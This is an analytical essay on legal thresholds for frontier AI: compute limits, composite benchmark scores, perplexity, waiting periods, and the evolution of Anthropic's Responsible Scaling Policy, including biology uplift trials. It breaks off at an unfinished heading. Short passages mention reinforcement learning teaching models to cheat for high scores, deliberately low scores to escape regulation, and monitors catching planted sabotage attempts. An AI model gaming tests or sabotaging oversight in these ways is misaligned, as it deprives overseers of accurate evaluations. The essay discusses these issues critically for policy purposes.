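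Distillation weakens the link between training computation and capability for small models. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the teacher's training computation. DistilBERT was much simpler than today's models, but developers now distil many of their smaller commercial models.

The training total excludes computation done when a model is used. A model can often solve a harder problem by writing out a longer chain of reasoning, or by making several attempts and picking the best. Tools such as web search and a coding environment also help. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that the AI Act, Biden's revoked order and a non-statutory British code attach no duty to computation at the time of use. The American state laws don't count it either.

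Adding such a duty would raise legal questions because the developer, the company that offers the service and the user may be different parties, and each can affect how much computation an answer takes. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy much more than counting the operations in a training run.

Total training compute can also be a poor guide to the risk from a specialised model. ESM3, a biology model, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of the European threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the model could help with some steps towards a biological weapon, so the Commission could designate it despite the low total.

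### Limits in proposed treaties

Some researchers want an international agreement that would ban training above a certain size, so for them the number matters even more. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals. Four set no limit, mostly because they deal with methods of verification. The other four, all from 2025, ban training above these amounts:

| Proposal | Banned above | Licensed or monitored above |
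|---|---|---|
| Scher and others | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and others | 10²⁵ FLOP | – |
| Miotti and others | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |

All four proposals respond to the same worry about catastrophe, but the compute threshold for the strictest ban is a thousand times lower than for the most permissive. The strictest ban would have prohibited Qwen-2.5 72B, which anyone can download, while the most permissive would have allowed every model on Epoch AI's list. A training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be illegal under two of the proposals and need a licence under the other two. The AI Act requires extra testing and reporting for a run of that size.

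Part of the spread probably comes from different views about how soon AI becomes dangerous and how large a safety margin to leave. Ease of enforcement is a reason to set a higher limit, since a lower one requires inspectors to find smaller computing facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail as the limit falls.

### The case against fixed thresholds and the case for a filter

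Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. As Ansari summarises it, she argued that the relation between training computation and risk is unstable, and that more computation does not always bring more risk. She also argued that thresholds ignore how people use a model after training, which accounts for much of its ability. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* draws on her work, though the company has a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects on legal grounds that the AI Act started out neutral between technologies, and that a threshold based only on a count of operations departs from that neutrality.

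In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the most suitable measure available for deciding which models deserve further scrutiny. It correlates with ability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can in principle verify it. On this view, high training compute should lead to testing, and only the test results should lead to restrictions. Transformer adds that the main alternative, testing every new model for dangerous abilities, would cost start-ups far more. Other measures, such as the number of users, are available only after release.

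Most of the evidence since 2024 supports Hooker's criticism of fixed compute thresholds. The falling amount of compute needed for a given ability, the o1 and R1-Zero results, and the growing number of models above the threshold all show that 10²⁵ FLOP indicates something different about a model each year. Anyone who uses it to measure danger will therefore be wrong more and more often.

Most of these findings don't undermine the case for using computing power as a filter, because a filter needs only to let few dangerous models through and doesn't have to rank models accurately. According to the article that reports the o1 scores, new abilities can still be expected to appear first among the models with the most computation. The forecasts do weaken the claim that a trigger burdens only a handful of companies, unless someone keeps raising the trigger. So far, outsiders can verify the count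 of computation only in principle.

A computing-power threshold misses dangerous models that fall below it. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 10 of them dangerous, and a full test costs $1 million per model. Testing every model costs $1 billion. If 20 models are above the threshold, including 9 of the dangerous ones, testing only those 20 costs $20 million and misses one dangerous model. If the link between computation and danger weakens so that only 5 of the 20 are dangerous, testing them still costs $20 million but misses five. The regulator would see only that fewer models had failed, and might mistake this for an improvement in safety.

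Testing some models below the line would reveal the change, but a small random sample would not be enough. If a regulator tested 100 of the 980 smaller models and found none dangerous, about 3% of the 980, or 29 models, could still be dangerous. The regulator would do better to pick smaller models that already score high on cheap public tests or specialise in a risky subject such as biology.

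## Statistical studies of turning test scores into a legal threshold

A regulator could also write the threshold in terms of test scores instead of computing power. The AI Act allows this, because a model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that it has them. But the Act gives no method for comparing two models when one is better at mathematics and the other at programming.

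### One score from several tests

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, worked out the fullest method so far. Theirs is another of the six expert studies for the EU's Joint Research Centre. The method has five steps:

1. Choose benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed questions and marking. Each should be general, public, widely used and cheap to run (they suggest less than $1,000 and three days of one person's time). A benchmark is too easy once the three best models are all within a percentage point of the maximum.
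2. Collect the results of many models, and put every benchmark on the same scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread.
3. Find the weighted sum of the results that varies most from model to model. Statisticians call this the first principal component. If models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, this one number captures most of the differences between them.
4. Use the weights to calculate a score for any new model.
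5. Pick a reference model, and count every model that scores at least as high as having high-impact capabilities.

They tried this on 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The first component accounted for 69% of the variance in the results. With results entered as fractions, so that 71.4% is 0.714, the formula was

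score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25.

For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the calculation is:

| Benchmark | Result | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.714 | 2.60 | 1.856 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.449 | 3.27 | 1.468 |
| MATH, hardest level | 0.603 | 2.30 | 1.387 |
| HumanEval | 0.823 | 1.98 | 1.630 |
| Total | | | 6.341 |

Subtracting 5.25 gives 1.09. The annex gives 1.108 because it uses unrounded weights. The reference model in the example, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 0.993, so Qwen is above the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.523 and is below it. The compute trigger classifies these two models the opposite way, because only Llama exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used nearly five times as much computation as Alibaba.

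A developer could save money by stopping testing early. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The next cut-offs are 40% on GPQA Diamond and 45% on MATH, and only models that pass them would take the expensive tests, in which a model works as an agent on software problems. All these percentages are illustrative. The wording doesn't specify whether a model is exempt if it misses either of these two cut-offs or only if it misses both. Llama 3.1 405B scored 35.9% on GPQA Diamond and 45.2% on MATH, so it would be exempt only if missing one cut-off is enough.

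Some of the results in the annex are plainly wrong. DeepSeek-R1 came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before answering, while DeepSeek-V3, from the same company, came fifth. Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, appears to have solved 73% of the hardest MATH problems, slightly more than OpenAI's o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the table a proof of concept with many known failures, so these errors don't discredit the method. But under a real law, a botched test like DeepSeek-R1's would exempt a powerful model.

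They also checked how much the ranking changes when the data change. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points to every result reversed the order of about 23 of the 528 pairs of models. Leaving out any one benchmark reversed 18 to 23 pairs. They consider the ranking robust enough for practical purposes, which is probably true for a general ranking.

A legal rule needs models near the threshold to be ranked correctly, though, and most pairs of models are far from it. Mistral Large had a combined score of 0.942, just below GPT-4o. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and four more correct answers would have put Mistral Large above the threshold. If those questions are a sample of all the questions someone might have asked, this benchmark alone gives the combined score a margin of error of about ±0.22, more than four times the gap between the two models.

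### Choosing the reference model

Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice of reference model to the enforcement authority, which should base it on "legal, policy and risk considerations". They picked GPT-4o arbitrarily, and add that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. The choice matters more than anything in the formula. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reach a threshold set at GPT-4o, but only two would reach one set at o1-preview.

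They recommend revising the benchmarks, thresholds and instructions every six months. Each time, the new threshold should separate the weakest of the "most advanced" models from the strongest of the rest. Somebody must therefore have already decided which models are the most advanced, although the score was supposed to be the basis for that decision.

The European Commission published the studies in October 2025 with a notice that they do not represent its position. Its July 2025 guidelines rely on training computation, and there is no public sign that it has since adopted the score.

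Hobbhahn and colleagues thought models might have saturated the HumanEval benchmark by May 2025, before the study came out, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, writes that many benchmarks are now obsolete. The law also sets a demanding standard for benchmarks. *Recital 111*, on the European Commission's website, says they should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and of the systemic risk that comes with them. The score is a reasonable summary of general ability, but Hobbhahn and colleagues did not test whether it predicts risk, and they treat its use for classifying systemic risk as outside their scope.

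### Safety tests and numbers of users

A model with middling general ability could still be good at helping with a cyberattack, so Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, recommends a second trigger based on tests for specific harms. Every general-purpose model would first take cheap tests of general ability and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceed a threshold or show warning signs, and models meant for areas such as medical diagnosis, would then take more thorough tests for particular dangers.

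Vanschoren describes the second-stage tests for hacking as fairly mature, but says those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. He warns that a simple numerical score will not give a complete picture of risk, and wants human experts to keep probing models as well. An expert group would set the thresholds.

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) looked at how many users a model has, mainly because they were concerned about bias. A model with slanted answers on a political subject has little effect on one person but might shift opinion across millions. The AI Act already presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it, but it gives no number for ordinary users.

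The count includes only people who interact with a model directly, not those who just read an article it wrote. Companies that offer a model would report every month how many people had sent it more than N requests. A company that connects its own app to the model would look like one user to the model's supplier, so that company would have to report too. Surveys would not work, because people often don't know which model they are using.

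Röttger and colleagues expect the threshold to be in the millions of users but do not give a value for N. They suggest collecting reports for several months before choosing the numbers, because nobody outside the companies knows how many people in the EU use each model. This is sensible, because officials could see in advance how many models each option would cover. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand the reports.

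All three studies leave the final number to an authority or an expert group. This is appropriate because the choice involves a value judgement, but it means the Commission has paid for good technical advice on these criteria and still has no threshold.

### How many trials a claim needs

A statute could instead limit how often a model does something dangerous, for example by giving usable instructions for a weapon. The 3/n rule for clean trials gives the amount of testing that such a limit requires. If each trial has a probability p of a dangerous result, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

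(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 300 clean trials, a tester can therefore say that the rate of dangerous answers is below 1%. To say it is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 clean trials. If users of a popular product make a million requests of the tested kind each day, 300 clean trials can't rule out nearly 10,000 dangerous answers a day.

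A rule that demanded 30,000 clean trials would also be much stricter on developers than it looks. A model with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass only 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a model would need a rate of about 1 in 585,000, nearly 60 times better than the stated limit. A rule that allowed one dangerous result in 47,500 trials would support the same claim about the model, but the model would need to be only about 13 times better than the limit to have the same 95% chance of passing. Whether the extra 17,500 trials are worth running depends on what they cost and on how harmful it is to pass a model that exceeds the limit compared with failing one that meets it.

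These figures assume independent trials. Suppose a tester writes 30 questions and rewords each one ten times. If the correlation between results on the same question is 0.5, the 300 trials carry about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%.

The trials must also resemble the situations the limit covers. Finding no failures on randomly chosen requests puts no bound on what a determined attacker could find by searching for the model's weakest point. More trials won't fix this, and they won't show that the questions measure the right danger or that a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is acceptable.

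### One try or several

A score also depends on what counts as success. Suppose a model gets 95% of a test's questions right on a single try, but only 85% right on every try when the tester repeats and rewords them. With a pass mark of 90%, it would pass on the first score and fail on the second, so the law has to specify which score to use.

The gap can be far larger on hard tasks. If a model breaks into a test network on 30% of its tries, and the tries are independent, then over five tries it succeeds at least once 83% of the time and succeeds every time only 0.2% of the time. "At least once" is usually the better measure for a rule about misuse, since an attacker can try again, while a rule about whether a safeguard works should require the model to refuse every time. Hobbhahn and colleagues do specify that their score uses one run of MMLU-Pro and the average of three runs for the other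 three benchmarks, so it measures typical performance on a single try.

### Whether the score measures anything

Tests of agents have more parts that can go wrong than multiple-choice tests do. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) divides these parts into the tasks, the simulated users or surroundings, and the marking, and argues that faults in the three compound. For example, if the tasks keep 70% of the valid signal, the simulation 80% and the marking 75%, then 42% is left (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban calls the formula a heuristic, and validity is not really a quantity that can be multiplied this way.

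The individual faults are well documented. Caban cites a review that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. In another study, changing the simulated user moved agents' success rates by up to nine percentage points.

Gaps in what benchmarks cover are a worse problem for a law about catastrophic risk. Caban also cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities and tendencies relevant to the AI Act. Most tested whether models make up facts or perform reliably, and none tested evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A regulator who averaged scores from all the public benchmarks in that collection would therefore have no direct evidence about those three.

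Caban proposes that when test scores decide whether a company complies with a law, markers should reach at least 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Markers can miss this standard even when they agree on most answers. If two markers each label 90% of a model's answers harmless, they would agree on 82% of the answers by chance alone. If they actually agree on 90%, their score is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Of the 55 papers on agent testing that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no statistic of this kind, but he chose the papers to illustrate various failures, so they are not a random sample.

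Once a score has legal consequences, the developer also has a reason to make its model score low. Qwen-2.5 72B would have fallen below the GPT-4o line with eight more wrong answers on GPQA Diamond. Under the staged version, a developer could avoid every later test by doing badly on the first. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions and let the regulator rerun the tests. They also expect concern for reputation to discourage deliberately low scores, since companies use the same benchmarks to advertise their models.

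### Perplexity

In late 2026, the leading companies began to argue publicly about a different yardstick. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared basis for safety limits (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the tester records the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next. Over n tokens,

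loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n, and perplexity = e^loss.

Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The loss is 1.04 and the perplexity is 2.8, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had 2.8 equally likely options. A better model that gave each token a probability of 0.8 would have a loss of 0.22 and a perplexity of 1.25.

OpenAI measures loss on some of its own code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements,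 and that no company cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough.

The measure has some advantages over counting FLOP. It reflects better algorithms and data as well as more computation, and unlike on many benchmarks, models don't reach the maximum score within a year or two. A new limit on training computation might also miss the most capable models. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that were the most capable of their time. If his figures include all the training that American state laws count, those models are below the laws' threshold.

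But nobody knows in advance what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2024) noted that loss is easier to predict than particular abilities. A company could forecast that its next model will reach a loss of 0.70 and still not know whether it will be able to design a pathogen.

The rate of change is also unclear. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Models would reach a limit set 0.1 below the current best model's loss in four and a half years at the first rate and in less than eight months at the second.

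In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) objects that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pre-training for two years, so the jump may be delayed progress that arrived all at once. If so, the loss should soon fall more slowly again. Others suspect a fault in the measurement, because OpenAI's held-out code set is small. There are still too few models from after February 2026 to tell whether either explanation is right.

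### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in December and argued that loss alone would be a poor limit (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The main difficulty is that it covers only pre-training, and much of a model's ability now comes from the reinforcement learning that follows. Anthropic combines many tests into an internal capability index, and it scored several OpenAI models. The Chinese commentator 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives these results:

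| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned of the same weakness in laws that assume larger pre-training runs are the main route to more capable models.

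Kaplan also worries that companies under a limit would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to cheat for a high score. He thinks this might be the more dangerous path. Nobody has tried such a limit, but the shift seems likely, since a company that can't improve one stage of training has a strong reason to improve the other.

Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors, and each has proposed a measure it already uses internally. The table still supports Kaplan's main point, and Pachocki had never suggested using loss alone.

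### What a limit on perplexity would have to specify

A legislature that wanted to set a legal threshold for perplexity would first need a common text on which to test every model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company now tests on its own code and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. If a regulator published a shared text, companies could train on it, so the regulator would have to keep the text secret, replace it regularly, and work out how to convert losses on the old text to losses on the new one.

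The law would also have to specify the unit over which a model's loss is averaged. Suppose two models assign a passage the same total probability, so each has a summed loss of 99. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their losses per token are 0.99 and 1.24, although they predict the text equally well. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for a change in how text is split into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve the problem.

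The timing of the measurement also matters, because a developer could stop pre-training just before the limit, call the next stage something else, and continue training. An inspector would need the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and would have to see the probabilities it assigns to each token, which ordinary black-box access doesn't provide.

The monitoring milestone also needs a numerical threshold. If the law required monitors to catch at least 99% of sabotage attempts, a company could show this by planting 300 attempts and catching them all, provided that the attempts were independent and resembled what a real model would do. Making the attempts realistic is much harder than making them independent.

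### A wait before a stronger model helps build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes requiring developers to wait before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. The wait is meant to keep AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can check them. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted one of 14 days and is delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks.

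A waiting period is easier to enforce than a limit on ability, because an inspector only has to check dates. But the law would still need a score to define "much stronger". One candidate is Epoch AI's public index of capabilities. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a score of 154 for Gemini 3 Pro, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year on this index, so the uncertainty about a single model equals roughly six months of progress. The uncertainty about the difference between two models is even larger.

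The choice of baseline also matters. If the wait applied to any model that scored at least 10 points above the one before it, a developer could release three models in a row with gains of 8 points each and reach 24 points without waiting. The law could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that went through a waiting period. The second release would then be 16 points ahead and would trigger the wait.

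Legislators would also have to decide when the waiting period starts and what counts as helping to build the next model. A company can use a model internally well before its release, and often before its training is complete. The rule would achieve little if engineers could use the model during the wait to fix bugs in the code that trains its successor. If they couldn't use it for any programming, the company would need a way to separate work on the next model from the rest of its software, and an inspector would need access to internal records to check.

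## What happened when companies tied safeguards to test results

Anthropic published the first safety framework based on capability thresholds, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. These frameworks are in effect a field trial of the thresholds that legislators now leave to developers. The trial's design is awkward because the companies chose the thresholds, ran most of the tests and wrote most of the reports. Anthropic's policy is the best-documented case.

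### If-then commitments

Under the 2023 design, a company names a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and promises a particular safeguard once a model has it. If the safeguard isn't ready, the company pauses. People who disagree about how soon AI will be dangerous can still agree on what to do if a test shows that it is. Holden Karnofsky, who developed the idea with METR and later joined Anthropic, also hoped that these promises would push companies to build safeguards faster and give regulators something to copy.

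The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a numerical threshold for one ability, a model's capacity to survive and copy itself without human help. A model would need the next set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024 the company replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Its best tests changed too often to specify in advance, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The company also dropped a required sixfold safety margin between current models and a threshold, because the science of evaluation could not support such a precise figure.

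In the same update, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step. It considered the risk from both lapses minimal. The second is more serious, because a model tested without these techniques can look less capable than it is.

### Switching on the safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. These include stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, and classifiers, which are separate programs that read conversations and block help with biological or chemical weapons. The threshold for applying the safeguards was the ability to give people with a basic technical background significant help with such weapons. Anthropic called the decision precautionary because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that Opus 4 had this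 ability.

The most direct evidence came from a planning trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. These are the main results from Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which uses the highest-scoring model where it did not test the same one throughout:

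| Test | Threshold for ASL-3 | Models with ASL-3 safeguards | Models without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to internet only | 2.8 times | 2.53 times (Opus 4) | 1.70 times (Sonnet 4) |
| Virology task 1 | 0.8 | 0.89 (Sonnet 4.5) | 0.76 (Haiku 4.5) |
| Virology task 2 | 0.8 | 0.91 (Opus 4.6) | 0.64 (Sonnet 4) |

Opus 4 was below the threshold in the planning trial, and Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway. The internet-only group scored 25%, so the threshold, 2.8 times that score, was 70%. The group with Opus 4 scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points. If that is the margin of error, the true score could be from 50% to 76%, a range that includes the threshold. Every participant also made critical errors, so a higher score did not mean a workable plan.

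Since then, Anthropic has given ASL-3 safeguards to any model about as capable as Opus 4 or better, and has reserved the expensive planning trial for weaker models that might not need those safeguards. This saves money and errs towards caution, but it also gives the company less reason to find out how dangerous its strongest models are when a novice uses them.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, more than nine months after it became unable to show that the risk was low. He mentioned a well-resourced randomised trial whose results were still to come, but did not name it. The largest public trial of this kind had appeared six days earlier, but it is unclear whether he meant that one.

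*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes that trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

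Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. More AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users also got further through the procedures at 21 of 22 steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

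With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all the tasks in a statistical model they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

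Results from computer-based tests are much more worrying. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions from about 5% to over 17%. One of the laboratory trial's researchers recalls in a post for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The laboratory trial is better evidence of how well novices can do hands-on work, but it tested models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since.

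### The grey zone

Companies are in what Karnofsky calls a "grey zone" when they can show neither that risk is low nor that it is high. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that a model would cross early enough for companies to avoid serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments. He expects companies to be in the grey zone for a long time.

The laboratory trial shows how this would affect a law. Suppose a statute required safeguards when AI made novices at least 1.5 times as likely to succeed. The trial's estimate was 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so neither a developer nor a regulator could show which side of the line the models were on. The safeguards would be compulsory only if the developer had to prove that its models were below the line. Assigning the burden of proof therefore means deciding whether it is worse to require unnecessary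 safeguards or to go without necessary ones.

In 2025 Anthropic accepted the burden of proof and used classifiers as a precaution. This was manageable, and Karnofsky credits the company's safeguards policy with getting many teams to work on the classifiers. Taking the same approach is much harder when the required safeguard is a pause that could last years.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept risk "below acceptable levels". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping the ASL-3 safeguards, from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protecting model weights against the best-funded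 state attackers is now only a recommendation.

Anthropic mainly argues that the total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. The company still promises to delay development either when it is clearly ahead with a model that could automate AI research, or when it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the risk. In place of the old promise, it publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

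Another reason was that the old policy gave the company an incentive to underrate its own models, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a pause. Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. He was arguing for the change, so his account isn't neutral, but it is unusual for a company to allow such an admission.

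In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund were also negative at first. They point out that a pause would have credibly signaled danger, while a report that admits high risk and justifies deployment anyway will cause less alarm. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more in return.

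Williams and Freund ended up more positive about the new policy, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. The old policy had an escape clause that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a threshold without equivalent ones. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would not keep. The critics are right that the commitment is weaker, because Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and needs a reason to go beyond them, whereas before it needed a reason to relax strong ones. How much this reduces safety depends on whether the company would have kept the old promise.

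### Thresholds that keep moving

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. The threshold for automating AI research shows how hard such a line is to word:

| In force from | Threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up AI development |
| March 2025 | The same two abilities, as separate thresholds |
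| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| April 2026 | A clarification that this means twice the progress in AI's overall abilities, not twice the productivity of researchers |
| July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI, and seems likely to accelerate further |

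Doubling progress is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined factor of 9, so two years of progress in one would be a factor of 81. Under the July wording, the threshold also depends on how fast progress would be without AI's help. If that rate had fallen to half the old one and AI tools doubled it, the overall rate would be unchanged and the company would not count the threshold as crossed.

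On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the entry-level researcher threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that threshold. Anthropic had been planning the rewrite for a year, so the timing doesn't show that it was avoiding a result. But outsiders had no way to check how close the model was to the threshold.

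Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. In February 2026 the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" a capable team. Since May it has covered models that can "functionally substitute" for the world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise need. Anthropic found in its August risk report that its models may significantly help such teams but do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

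The new wording is stricter in one respect, although the change looks like a company raising its threshold just as its models reached it. The old threshold required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19, while the new one requires only comparable damage. The new one also specifies a baseline, a world with the best AI models of 2023. A model could therefore cross either threshold without crossing the other.

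### A safeguard that was off

A threshold helps only if the safeguard tied to it works. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The roughly 50,000 people with access had about 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so no reviewer saw the traffic.

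When Anthropic found the gap, it had a model search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that similar gaps were now more likely, and raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

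In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but changed the rating because of uncertainty. Neither label comes with a probability, so readers can't tell how much the estimate changed.

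### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

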